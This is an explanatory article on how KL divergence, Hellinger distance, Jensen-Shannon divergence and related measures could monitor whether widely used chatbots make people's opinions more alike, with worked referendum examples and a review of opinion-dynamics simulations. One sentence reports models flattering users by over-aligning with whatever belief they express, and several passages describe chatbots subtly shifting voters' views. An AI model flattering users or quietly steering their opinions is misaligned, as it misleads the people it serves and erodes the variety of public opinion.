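# Measuring whether a shared AI model makes people's opinions more alike: Kullback-Leibler divergence and Hellinger distance as monitors

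## What would it mean for a shared AI model to make opinions more alike?

Homogenisation of opinion is a fall in the variety of opinions across a population. Critics have blamed it on schools, churches and television, and researchers now raise the same concern about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. If many people ask the same model about an issue and most of them get much the same answer, their views may come to resemble that answer and each other.

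The Kullback-Leibler divergence and the Hellinger distance, two quantities from probability theory, measure how much two sets of percentages differ. Researchers have used both to quantify polarisation in simulated societies, and someone could in principle use them to monitor a real one, though no published study appears to have done so yet. Anyone who tried would first have to decide what to measure, because "more alike" can mean several things.

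Suppose a city holds a referendum on charging drivers to enter its centre. A voter who opposes the charge asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot discusses traffic, air quality and the burden on people who commute by car, and recommends the charge provided the money goes to buses. Because of the point about buses, she would now tick "oppose" on a survey where last month she would have ticked "strongly oppose". A hundred thousand other people in the city ask the same thing that week, and most of them read the same few considerations in roughly the same order.

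Not long ago this would have been a marginal case. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) includes a survey of 2,499 British adults taken in the days after the July 2024 general election, in which 9% had used AI chatbots for political information in the previous four weeks, compared with 54% for television. Use of these products has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. In October 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two counts overlap because many people use both products, and neither measures how often people ask about contested questions.

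These people also don't all use the same model. Rijo cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of American prompts across seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. (Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes.) This competition may matter less than it seems to, though. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a survey of research on variation in model output, cites work in which independently trained models produced similar responses to open-ended requests. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that if developers train their systems on overlapping data and for similar objectives, users of rival products could still converge on the same behaviour. Dhingra also describes models that flatter users by over-aligning with whatever belief they express, and a model that did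 this with everyone would leave the city as divided as before.

### Opinion distributions and model distributions

An opinion distribution is the share of a population that gives each possible answer to a question. If we ask a sample of residents about the road charge and offer five answers, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", we get five percentages that sum to 100. We can plot these as a histogram, which is how *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2016) represents attitudes.

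A model can have a distribution over the same five answers. To measure it, someone asks the model the question many times, in different wordings and perhaps different languages, and records which answer each response expresses. The model distribution is the share of responses that express each answer, over a stated set of prompts. The set has to be stated because the results depend on it. Dhingra cites studies in which models gave culturally different answers to the same question depending on the language of the prompt. Treating a chatbot's reply as a survey answer is also somewhat awkward, since many replies contain several views and no single answer.

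Drift toward the model means that the population's opinion distribution moves toward the model distribution. This can happen without homogenisation, and neither drift nor homogenisation is the same as a fall in polarisation.

### Alike, closer to the model, or less polarised

Bramson and colleagues distinguish nine senses of polarisation and give a formula for each. Dispersion suits a single survey question best. With the five possible answers placed at equal steps from 0 to 1, dispersion is twice the average distance between each person's answer and the mean. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people are split evenly between the two ends.

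The table below starts from an invented city and changes it in three ways. Each block stands for 10% of the residents, or of the model's responses. The last three rows measure variety (the chance that two residents picked at random give different answers), polarisation as dispersion, and distance to the model (here, the percentage of residents who would have to change their answer for the city to match the model).

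| | Model | City at the start | More alike | Closer to the model | Less polarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 0 | █████ 50 | ███████ 70 | ██ 20 | █ 10 |
| Oppose | █ 10 | █ 10 | 0 | █ 10 | █████ 50 |
| Neither | █ 10 | █ 10 | 0 | █ 10 | █ 10 |
| Support | ███ 30 | █ 10 | 0 | █ 10 | ██ 20 |
| Strongly support | █████ 50 | ██ 20 | ███ 30 | █████ 50 | █ 10 |
| Chance that two residents differ | | 68% | 42% | 68% | 68% |
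| Polarisation (dispersion) | | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Would have to change to match the model | | 50% | 70% | 20% | 50% |

In the "more alike" column, the people in between have joined the two camps, mostly the larger one. Variety has fallen, since two strangers now disagree 42% of the time instead of 68%, but the city is more polarised and further from the model. In the "closer to the model" column, 30% of residents have switched from strong opposition to strong support. This mirrors the starting histogram, so variety and polarisation are unchanged, while the distance to the model drops from 50% to 20%. In the last column, both camps have softened by one step, which reduces polarisation by almost a third without changing variety or the distance to the model.

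These results depend partly on how one counts. The variety figure ignores the order of the answers, so "oppose" counts as no closer to "strongly oppose" than one end of the scale is to the other. Dispersion takes the order into account. Real changes will usually mix the three events, but a fall in the polarisation figure alone is not enough to infer that the model was involved, and anyone watching only variety would have missed the column in which nearly a third of the city changed sides.

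Bramson and colleagues count consensus within groups as a form of polarisation. They cite the American Congress, whose members voted with their party about 65% of the time in the early 1970s and more than 85% in the early 2000s. Members of each party had become more alike, which made Congress more polarised in that sense. The same could happen to the public if each party's supporters favoured a different chatbot.

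### When is convergence harmful?

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) make the fullest case against convergence in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*. According to Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an article from the authors' university, it came out as an opinion paper in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026. They argue that training a model to predict the next piece of text favours common continuations over rare ones, and that the training text over-represents some languages and cultures. Additional training on human ratings tends to narrow the output further. People then absorb the model's phrasing and framing into their own writing, some of which is used to train later models.

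On their account, all this pulls opinions toward a centre near the norms of wealthy, English-speaking populations in the global North, not a neutral one. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that homogenisation harms minorities and also impoverishes everyone else by erasing what is deviant.

Sourati and colleagues argue that variety matters even to people who are happy with the common view, because groups solve problems better when their members think differently. In one of their examples, children sorted animals. Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped them by shared habitat or dependence on one another, while European-American children tended to group them by biological kind. A society with both habits notices more than it would with only one.

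A shared model can also make each person's judgement more accurate while making the majority's less accurate, a loss that no individual member can see. Suppose 1,001 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and judge independently. Their majority will almost certainly be right. If they all follow a model that is right 90% of the time, each person is much better informed, but the majority is right only 90% of the time because all 1,001 votes now reflect the same judgement.

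Much of the evidence in the review concerns style and ideas, and less of it concerns opinions of the kind surveys measure. In one experiment, people working with ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more elaborate ones, but their ideas differed less from one person to the next. In another, Indian participants who wrote about subjects such as food with a model's help produced essays closer to those of Americans. Sourati and colleagues also acknowledge a lack of studies that follow people's thinking over long periods. The mechanism is plausible and the laboratory results fit it, but those results do not establish that the distribution of public opinion has narrowed.

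One reply to these concerns is that some convergence is good. Opinions become less varied when more people learn that a vaccine works or what a ballot measure would do, and that is no loss. Dhingra builds this reply into a framework in which variation has no value of its own and is desirable only for some tasks. On factual questions and on safety, variation in a model's answers amounts to error, while in brainstorming and in the representation of social groups, sameness is the failure. Some questions require both consistency and variety. For example, someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain needs consistent facts about dangerous doses and a wide range of possible treatments. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) makes a similar division by type of task. Both works concern what models write, though, and applying the idea to what people believe is a further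 step. Giving everyone the correct date of an election does no harm to pluralism, but giving everyone the same view of the candidates might, even if the view is reasonable.

Shared conventions are a second kind of benign convergence. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes a tradeoff in which help from a common model may make each writer easier to understand but the population's language less diverse. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the influence on everyday writing is "not inherently negative".

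People disagree most about whether convergence is good or bad when the opinions are political. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, an analysis for the *Financial Times*, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and social beliefs to test how chatbots shape political conversations. He found that all the chatbots he tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions and toward moderate, expert-aligned ones, but not all toward the same position. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, steered toward the centre-right on average. A critique in UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" as social science. If the result holds, someone worried about extremism will welcome it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI, grants that convergence may look desirable in a polarised world but warns that it can stifle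 dissent and suppress minority views, particularly in ethics and politics, where there may be no single truth to converge on.

When a community is trying to discover something, it also matters when its opinions become alike. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) identifies the danger for intellectual communities as premature convergence, meaning agreement before anyone has explored the alternatives, but also acknowledges that sustained disagreement causes friction and loss of coordination. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) simulates this idea. Its artificial researchers can consult an AI adviser that gives each of them the method of whoever is currently doing best, and the study tracks how good their solutions are and how long their methods stay different. On this view, the concern is how much variety the community keeps while it is still searching, not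 whether it agrees at the end.

The dispute seems to be about which questions are at stake and how people came to agree, and no measure of distance between distributions can settle either. A fall in variety will look the same whether people in a city have learned a fact or stopped debating a question they should have kept debating. Whoever runs a monitor therefore has to judge which questions are factual and which are contested when choosing them. The sensible approach is to keep the two kinds separate and to treat convergence on contested questions as a reason to investigate, not yet as a harm.

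### Why individuals would not notice

People may not notice a chatbot changing their minds, because the change per person can be tiny. In the referendum, suppose that a million voters would reject the charge by 510,000 to 490,000 without the model, but that conversations with it lead one opponent in 25 to switch. The charge then passes by 510,400 to 489,600. Of every 25 opponents, 24 vote as they would have anyway. The one who switches has found a decent argument convincing, which is ordinary during a campaign, and has no way of knowing that about 20,000 others got the same argument from the same model.

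*Beyond Accuracy* describes the worry as a "subtle but cumulative convergence of user beliefs". Conversation could spread this convergence to people who don't use the model. In Grimmett's article, Sourati describes feeling pressure to align when many people nearby think and speak in a certain way, and that pressure would also reach someone who had never used a chatbot.

An effect like this would show up, if at all, in the percentages for the whole population. Monitoring it would mean surveying people on the same questions at intervals, sampling the model's answers to them, and checking whether people's answers are growing more alike and whether they are moving toward the model's. A two-point shift is enough to reverse the referendum, but sampling error or an eventful week of news could also produce a shift that small.

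## How do the two measures compare opinion distributions?

Checking whether a city's answers are moving toward a chatbot's requires a number for how far apart two histograms are. One such number is the percentage of people who would have to change their answer to make the histograms match. KL divergence and Hellinger distance also compare two histograms answer by answer, but they weigh the gaps differently, and KL can be especially sensitive to an answer that hardly anyone gives.

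We can calculate both measures by hand by comparing the distribution of the city's opinions on the proposed road charge, before anything has changed, with that of the model's answers, which never include "strongly oppose". We can also use these distributions to calculate the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which is related to KL but is always finite.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

To calculate KL, we divide each answer's share in one distribution by its share in the other, take the logarithm, and average the results using the first distribution's shares as weights:

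KL(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer i in the two distributions. An answer with no share in the first distribution adds nothing to the sum. Base-2 logarithms give a result in bits, and natural logarithms, which many papers use, give a number about 31% smaller. The table shows the calculation with the model as the first distribution, and has two columns for the other measures.

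| | City | Model | Model × log₂(model ÷ city) | √(city × model) | Average of city and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly oppose | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Oppose | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| Support | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.173 | 0.20 |
| Strongly support | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.661 | 0.316 | 0.35 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.136 | 0.689 | 1 |

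So KL(model, city) is about 1.14 bits. *Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers several ways to understand such a number, including as a measure of surprise. An answer we expect half the time carries one bit of surprise, and an answer we expect once in a thousand carries about ten. Someone who knows the city well and assumes the chatbot will answer like a typical resident would be surprised by 1.14 bits more per response, on average, than if she knew the model's real habits. She would also waste 1.14 bits per response, on average, if she compressed the chatbot's answers with a code designed for the city's.

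With the roles swapped, a man who has only ever talked to the chatbot asks the city's residents what they think. Half of them answer "strongly oppose", which he thought was impossible. The formula divides 0.5 by zero, so KL(city, model) is infinite.

KL is infinite whenever the second distribution gives zero probability to an answer that occurs in the first. This makes it very sensitive to rare answers. In the table below, the model's share of "strongly oppose" falls from 1% to 0.1% and then to zero, while its share of "strongly support" rises by the same amount.

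| Model's share of "strongly oppose" | KL(city, model) | KL(model, city) | Hellinger distance | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.40 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 4.06 | 1.12 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Users would hardly notice the difference between these three chatbots, but KL(city, model) ranges from 2.40 bits to infinity. KL(model, city) is safer for a monitor because it stays finite as long as every answer the model gives also appears in the survey. This is usually true of a large survey with five options.

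*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) warns that the choice of direction can also decide which of two models looks closer to the public. Suppose one chatbot answers "strongly oppose" 96% of the time and gives each of the other answers 1% of the time. A second chatbot gives the five answers, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", 10%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 70% of the time. On KL(city, model) the second chatbot is closer to the city, at 1.00 bits against 1.39, because it gives every answer at least 5% of the time. On KL(model, city) the first is closer, at 0.76 bits against 0.93, because half the city shares the answer it nearly always gives. Both readings are reasonable, so anyone reporting a KL figure needs to state the direction.

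### Hellinger distance and JS divergence

The Hellinger distance avoids division altogether. For each answer, we multiply the two shares and take the square root. The sum of these square roots is the affinity, which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they have no answer in common. The distance is then:

H(P, Q) = √(1 − Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ))

The affinity between the city and the model is 0.689, so the squared Hellinger distance is 0.311 and the distance is 0.56. An answer that the model never gives adds zero to the affinity, which makes the distance larger but can't push it above 1. Swapping the city and the model doesn't change the distance. The Hellinger distances for the two rival chatbots are nearly equal, at 0.41 for the one that opposes the charge and 0.40 for the one that supports it.

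JS divergence keeps KL's logarithms but compares each distribution with the average of the two, which is the last column of the first table:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL from the city to the average is 0.239 bits, and KL from the model to the average is 0.433 bits. JS is the mean of these, about 0.34 bits. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) proves that JS can never exceed 1 bit, because the average gives every answer at least half the share that either distribution gives it. No ratio inside the logarithm can therefore be larger than 2, and log₂ 2 is 1.

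*Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) writes the same quantity in terms of entropy, which measures how unpredictable a random answer is. The entropy of the city's answers is 1.96 bits and that of the model's is 1.69, for a mean of 1.82. An equal mixture of the two has an entropy of 2.16 bits. The JS divergence is the difference, 0.34 bits, which is the unpredictability added by mixing two different sets of answers.

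Hellinger distance also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going directly. This is useful for monitoring. If the city's opinion distribution this year is 0.05 from last year's, its distance to an unchanged model can't have risen or fallen by more than 0.05. The square root of the JS divergence, called the JS distance, also obeys the inequality, according to *Two tales for a geometric Jensen--Shannon divergence* (2025). KL has no such limit, and a single respondent who gives an answer that the model never gives can raise KL(city, model) from a small number to infinity.

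Readers who compare figures across papers should check whether the author has taken the square root. In the example, JS divergence is 0.34 and its square root, JS distance, is 0.58, but some authors abbreviate both to "JSD". Some papers also give the formula for the squared Hellinger distance (0.31 here) but call it the Hellinger distance (0.56).

On any one question, Hellinger distance and JS divergence contain much the same information, because JS divergence in bits always lies between 1 and about 1.44 times the squared Hellinger distance. Their averages over many questions can still change by different amounts. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) compared several models' answers with Pew Research Center surveys on religion and society in 12 Asian countries and territories. When they questioned the model Gemma 3 in Sinhala instead of English, its average JS divergence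 from Sri Lankan opinion fell from 0.47 to 0.32, while its average Hellinger distance fell only from 0.49 to 0.47. They interpret this as a sign that the local language improves the overlap between the distributions but leaves deeper shifts in probability uncorrected. The difference may instead result from how the two measures are calculated. Hellinger distance involves a square root and JS divergence does not, so improvement on a few questions with very large gaps changes the JS average more.

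### When each person gives one answer

So far the comparison has been between a whole city and a model. *Mathematical measures of societal polarisation* (Adams, White and Araujo, 2022) proposes measuring whether people are becoming more like each other by calculating KL or Hellinger for every pair of people and taking the mean. This works in the paper's simulations, where one type of simulated person holds an opinion represented by a bell curve, with a position and a degree of uncertainty, and two such curves nearly always overlap.

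Survey respondents tick one box. Shankar and colleagues use the usual coding, which gives each respondent a distribution with a 1 for the chosen answer and a 0 for all the others. If two neighbours choose different answers, the KL divergence between them contains 1 divided by 0 and is infinite. One disagreement anywhere in the city therefore makes the average KL infinite, so the average is the same for a nearly unanimous city as for a deeply divided one.

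Hellinger survives, but in a much simpler form. If two people give the same answer, their affinity is 1 and the squared distance is 0. If they give different answers, every product in the affinity contains a zero, so the squared distance is 1. The average over all pairs is therefore the share of pairs who disagree. To work that out, pick one resident at random. The chance that she gives answer i is pᵢ, and the chance that a second random resident gives some other answer is 1 − pᵢ. Adding up over all the answers gives:

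average H² = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

For the city this is 1 − (0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.68, which matches the earlier 68% chance that two residents differ. The formula allows a resident to be paired with herself, but this makes no practical difference in a large city. The unsquared Hellinger distance and the JS divergence in bits are also 0 or 1 for such pairs, so their averages are 68% as well. The sum of squared shares is Simpson's index, which has been a standard way to describe categorical data since 1949. When each person gives one answer, a monitor of the spread among users can therefore subtract Simpson's index from 1 instead of calculating Hellinger distances.

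An analyst could keep KL finite by replacing the zeros with a small probability, but the scale would then depend on an arbitrary choice. If every unchosen answer gets 1%, KL between two people who disagree is always 6.26 bits, and the city's average is 68% of that, or 4.25 bits. If every unchosen answer gets 0.1%, the average for the same city is 6.74 bits. The only information about the city in either average is how often people disagree.

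Survey questions could preserve more information about each person's opinion by asking respondents to spread 100 points over the five answers according to how much each appeals to them. Suppose one respondent puts 60 on "oppose" and 40 on "neither", and another does the reverse. If they had to tick one box, they would count as disagreeing completely, but the squared Hellinger distance between their point distributions is only 0.02. But these questions take longer to answer, and few existing surveys include them. The lack of existing data is a serious drawback for anyone who needs a record from before chatbots became popular.

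None of this affects the distance to the model, as long as the analyst first pools everyone's answers into one opinion distribution. Measuring each person's distance to the model and then averaging gives a different result. Even if the city's opinion distribution matched the model's exactly, the average squared Hellinger distance between a single resident and the model would be 0.42, because each resident holds one view and the model expresses several.

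### Why these measures miss the order of the answers

Suppose every member of a cycling club strongly supports the road charge in spring, and 30% soften to "support" over the summer. In a second club, which also began with unanimous strong support, 30% switch to "strongly oppose". Most people would say opinion changed far more in the second club, but both clubs have the same Hellinger distance (0.40) and the same JS divergence (0.17) between their spring and summer distributions. The chance that two members differ also rises from 0% to 42% in both.

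This happens because all the formulas compare each answer's share in one distribution with the same answer's share in the other and then add up the results, so shuffling the labels doesn't change the sum. KL also ignores the order of the answers. That is appropriate for questions such as "which party would you vote for?", where there may be no agreed order. On a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", it discards information respondents gave about how strongly they support or oppose something.

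The Wasserstein distance does take the order of the answers into account. It is the least total movement needed to turn one histogram into the other, counting both how many people move and how far. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with survey respondents using a shortcut that works on ordered scales. At each boundary between neighbouring answers, we find the gap between the two distributions' shares of people below it, then add up the gaps. In the city, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of residents lie below the four boundaries, compared with 0%, 10%, 20% and 50% for the model. The gaps sum to 1.8, so residents would have to move an average of 1.8 steps along the scale for the city to match the model. In the cycling clubs, the average is 0.3 steps in the first and 1.2 in the second.

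Researchers who compare models with public opinion often choose a measure to suit the question. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) and *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) use JS distance where the answers have no order and Wasserstein where they do. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two equal weight in a combined score. A drawback of Wasserstein is that someone must decide how far apart the answers are. It is convenient to treat the step from "neither" to "support" as equal to the step from "support" to "strongly support", but nobody knows whether respondents experience it that way.

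### Measuring division on an ordered scale

Wasserstein distance can also measure how divided a population is, by comparing it with the most divided population possible. In *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, Lee and Sobel (2024) use as their reference a public with half its members at each end of the scale. The index rises to a maximum of 1 as the real distribution approaches that reference. They explain that Hellinger and KL would not work here because, if nobody in the real population is exactly at either end, the two distributions have no answers in common. Hellinger then stays at its maximum and KL stays infinite, even if people move most of the way to the extremes.

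Lee and Sobel derive their index from explicit requirements. Polarisation should rise when people move from the centre toward an extreme, and it should not fall when people on the same side of the centre bunch together. Variance, a common measure in opinion research, fails the second requirement because it falls when people bunch together in this way. Lee and Sobel apply the index to a survey from the winter of 2020–21 in which people in 11 countries rated, from 0 to 100, whether governments should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. The United States and United Kingdom were the most polarised, and China, France and India the least. Some rankings depend on which version of the index is used. France was more polarised than China when moving a person counted in proportion to the distance moved, but less polarised when it counted in proportion to the distance squared.

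Bao and Gill (2024), in *A nonparametric entropy-based measure of mass political polarization*, try to avoid assumptions about the spacing between points on a scale. They cut the scale at each boundary in turn and calculate how evenly the cut divides the population, using an entropy formula that gives 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone is on one side. Their measure is the average over all the cuts. To test it, they showed 250 people recruited online pairs of bar charts and asked which looked more polarised. The measure matched people's choices about two-thirds of the time, while variance and another common statistic, the bimodality coefficient, did worse than chance. Bao and Gill's measure also shows a steep long-term fall in polarisation in American attitudes to gay rights, whereas the bimodality coefficient shows a rise since 1988 because it is sensitive to a small but persistent group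 of opponents.

A simpler option is to measure how many steps apart two randomly picked people are on average, rather than how often they disagree, and divide by the largest possible average. Gestefeld, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing attitude distributions to characterize attitude polarization in Europe*, compared this average gap with other measures on 4,155 distributions from the European Social Survey, which covered 33 countries between 2002 and 2018. Each distribution showed how one country answered one question in one year, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average gap had a correlation of 0.99 with both the standard deviation and the mean distance from the average answer, and 0.96 with an index of disagreement. In theory these measures can rank distributions differently, but the textbook cases where they do hardly resemble real public opinion.

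The result changed in one variation, which gave extra weight to large groups. Some economists use this weighting because they argue that a person feels more antagonism when many others share her position. With a strong version of it, the correlation with the average gap fell to 0.39, and with the strongest version the underlying theory allows, it was −0.23. An analyst who wants to measure rival camps rather than distance between individuals could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from the same data.

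The next table applies these measures to the four versions of the city from the previous section. The first four rows measure variety or division within the city, and the last two measure its distance to the model.

| | City at the start | More alike | Closer to the model | Less polarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that two residents differ | 68% | 42% | 68% | 68% |
| Average gap between random pairs (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
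| Bao and Gill's measure | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Lee and Sobel's index | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Hellinger distance to the model | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Wasserstein distance to the model, in steps | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The average gap and Bao and Gill's measure are almost identical because both can be written as an average over the boundaries of the scale, and the two formulas differ by at most 0.03 at each boundary. This weakens the claim to have avoided assumptions about spacing, since giving every boundary equal weight has nearly the same effect as assuming that the steps are equal. A monitor could also use the average gap, which is easier to explain, and lose very little.

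In the "more alike" column, the measures that account for order barely detect the change. Two residents now disagree much less often, but when they do, they are at opposite ends of the scale. These effects almost cancel out in the average gap, which falls only from 0.86 to 0.84. Lee and Sobel's index falls further because the camps have become less equal in size, but dispersion rises. Measures that account for order therefore can't replace the chance of disagreement as a test for homogenisation. A monitor needs the chance of disagreement to detect a loss of variety, and the average gap to show whether the people who still disagree are moving apart.

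Both statistics are averages over pairs, so they can be broken down by type of pair. Gestefeld and colleagues do this to work out how much of a country's polarisation involves extremists, moderates or people in the centre. A monitor could instead separate pairs of chatbot users, pairs of non-users and mixed pairs. If variety were falling only among users, the component for pairs of users would drop, but the total might barely change.

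### Jensen-Shannon distance on a real survey

In *Ideological polarization in static networks*, Di Ciocco, Pérez-Martínez and colleagues (2025) applied JS distance to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of political attitudes. They took 11 questions and formed all 55 possible pairs. For each pair, they built a two-dimensional histogram of how many respondents gave each combination of answers, then measured the JS distance between every two histograms.

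An algorithm that groups similar items sorted the 55 histograms into two clusters. One contained pairs of questions where Americans mostly agreed on both or were divided on only one, and the other contained pairs where they were divided on both. So JS distance picked out recognisable patterns in real answers, even though it ignores order. The researchers left out respondents who took no position, who were a substantial group on some questions. A monitor would have to be more careful, because leaving out undecided people would hide part of the change if a chatbot persuaded them to take a side.

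Di Ciocco and colleagues compared different questions in a single year, whereas a monitor would compare the same questions across years. Their two-dimensional histograms would still be useful for that, because they can show a loss of variety that no single question shows. Suppose a city is split evenly on the road charge and evenly on a new housing plan, with no relation between opinions on the two. Two random residents then differ on at least one issue 75% of the time. If supporters of the charge all come to support the housing plan, and opponents all come to oppose it, both questions remain split 50–50, but the chance that two residents differ on at least one falls to 50%. The distance for each question alone would be zero, but the JS distance between the old and new two-dimensional histograms would be 0.56.

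## What did simulated societies show about the two measures?

Averaging KL or Hellinger over every pair of people works badly for tick-box surveys, but Adams and colleagues designed it for simulations, where each simulated person, or agent, can hold an opinion with a stated degree of uncertainty. Researchers can also see when the agents have split into camps and check whether a measure reflects the split.

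Such simulations usually quantify polarisation by counting clusters of opinion. Adams and colleagues wanted a better measure, because five clusters suggest a divided society even if 85% of the agents belong to one of them, and two clusters may be so broad that they mostly overlap. The problem with variance is that it shrinks toward zero over time in standard models of social influence, as *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) points out, whereas many people believe that real polarisation is rising.

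### How the agents change their minds

Adams and colleagues used two models. The simpler one comes from *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002). Each agent's opinion is a single number between 0 and 1. At every step, each agent adopts the average of all opinions within a fixed distance, ε, of its own, including its own. If ε is 0.2 and three agents hold opinions of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the first two both move to 0.35, while the third stays at 0.9 because no other agent's opinion is within 0.2 of its own.

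Opinions in this model stop changing after a finite number of steps. By then, any two agents either agree exactly or are more than ε apart, according to *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026). A larger ε usually leaves fewer clusters, but *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions a case Hegselmann found in which a slight increase in ε turned a consensus into five clusters.

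The other model comes from Martins (2008), in *Bayesian Updating Rules in Continuous Opinion Dynamics Models*. Here an opinion is a bell curve. Its centre is the agent's best guess about some quantity, and its standard deviation is the agent's uncertainty. Agents talk in random pairs and tell each other their guesses. In the version that Adams and colleagues used, they also reveal how uncertain they are. Each listener allows for the possibility that the speaker knows nothing useful, and considers this more likely the further apart their guesses are. The listener then updates its guess:

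new guess = p* × (weighted average of the two guesses) + (1 − p*) × old guess

Here p* is the listener's trust in the speaker, from 0 to 1, and the weighted average favours whichever agent is more certain. This is the form in *The Role of Mistrust in the Modelling of Opinion Adoption* (2021), an earlier paper by the same team. (The later paper on polarisation prints p* and 1 − p* the wrong way round.)

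Suppose two agents guess 0.4 and 0.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.1, and both assume that 70% of speakers know something useful. Trust is then 0.84, so their guesses move to about 0.44 and 0.46, and each agent's uncertainty falls to 0.08. If the second agent had guessed 0.9, trust would have been 0.01, and the first agent's guess would have moved from 0.4 to 0.403.

Agreement makes agents more certain, and more certain agents trust fewer others. In one long run with 20,000 agents, Martins found that average uncertainty fell from 0.1 to about 0.000016. Most opinions ended up close together but not identical, and the agents had almost stopped influencing each other. *Extremism definitions in opinion dynamics models* (2020) notes that agents everywhere on the scale become unable to learn, not only those at the extremes.

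### The simulations and two rival measures

Adams and colleagues simulated societies of 1,000 agents, any of whom could influence any other, and ran each setting 100 times. They tried six values of ε in the Hegselmann-Krause model and five levels of initial uncertainty in the Martins model. As opinions changed, they tracked the mean KL divergence and mean Hellinger distance over all pairs of agents, along with two measures from network theory.

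The network measures depend on who can influence whom. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, two agents have a link if their opinions are within ε of each other. In the Martins model, every pair has a link whose strength is the trust between them. Min-max flow is the smallest total link strength that must be cut to split the network in two. It is 999 when all 1,000 agents have full-strength links to each other, and 0 once any group has separated from the rest.

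The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. If every agent forwards a copy of each letter it receives to everyone it is linked to, including itself, the spectral radius is the factor by which the number of letters eventually grows each round. Adams and colleagues prove that when a society consists of separate clusters with full links inside them, the spectral radius is the size of the largest cluster, which would be 600 for a society split 600 to 400.

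If one agent leaves a consensus of 1,000, min-max flow drops from 999 to 0, but the spectral radius drops only from 1,000 to 999. In the simulations, min-max flow did little more than distinguish consensus from division, and it took the most computing time. The spectral radius gave more detail. When initial uncertainty in the Martins model was 0.14, about the level needed for consensus, it showed that between about 10 and 100 agents broke away and the rest stayed together, rather than the society splitting in half.

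### What happened to mean KL

In the Martins runs that split into clusters, mean KL grew exponentially and kept growing after the clusters had formed. It grew because agents became more certain, not because the clusters moved apart. When two members of the same cluster talk, they agree, which halves each one's variance (the square of its uncertainty). Halving an agent's variance roughly doubles the KL from every agent in another cluster to that agent. Adams and colleagues calculate that one such conversation multiplies mean KL by 1 + 2/n in a society of n agents, or by 1.002 for 1,000 agents.

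Conversations between members of different clusters have almost no effect, because the two agents don't trust each other. The growth rate therefore depends on how often a random pair comes from the same cluster. With two equal clusters this happens in half of all conversations, and with four it happens in a quarter. Adams and colleagues turn this into an estimate of the number of clusters:

clusters = log(1 + 2/n) ÷ (increase in log mean KL per conversation)

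For 1,000 agents, the formula implies that mean KL doubles about every 690 conversations when there are two clusters and about every 1,390 when there are four. A faster rise in mean KL, which is meant to measure polarisation, therefore indicates fewer clusters.

The estimates were close to the number of clusters that a standard clustering algorithm found. The table shows averages over the 100 runs at each setting.

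| Initial uncertainty | Clusters counted | Clusters estimated from KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.10 | 2.03 | 1.92 |
| 0.05 | 4.18 | 3.82 |

The estimates are between 4% and 9% too low, perhaps partly because the derivation assumes clusters of equal size. The method has the advantage that it can give fractions, so an estimate of 1.11 describes a society that mostly agrees but has a small breakaway group.

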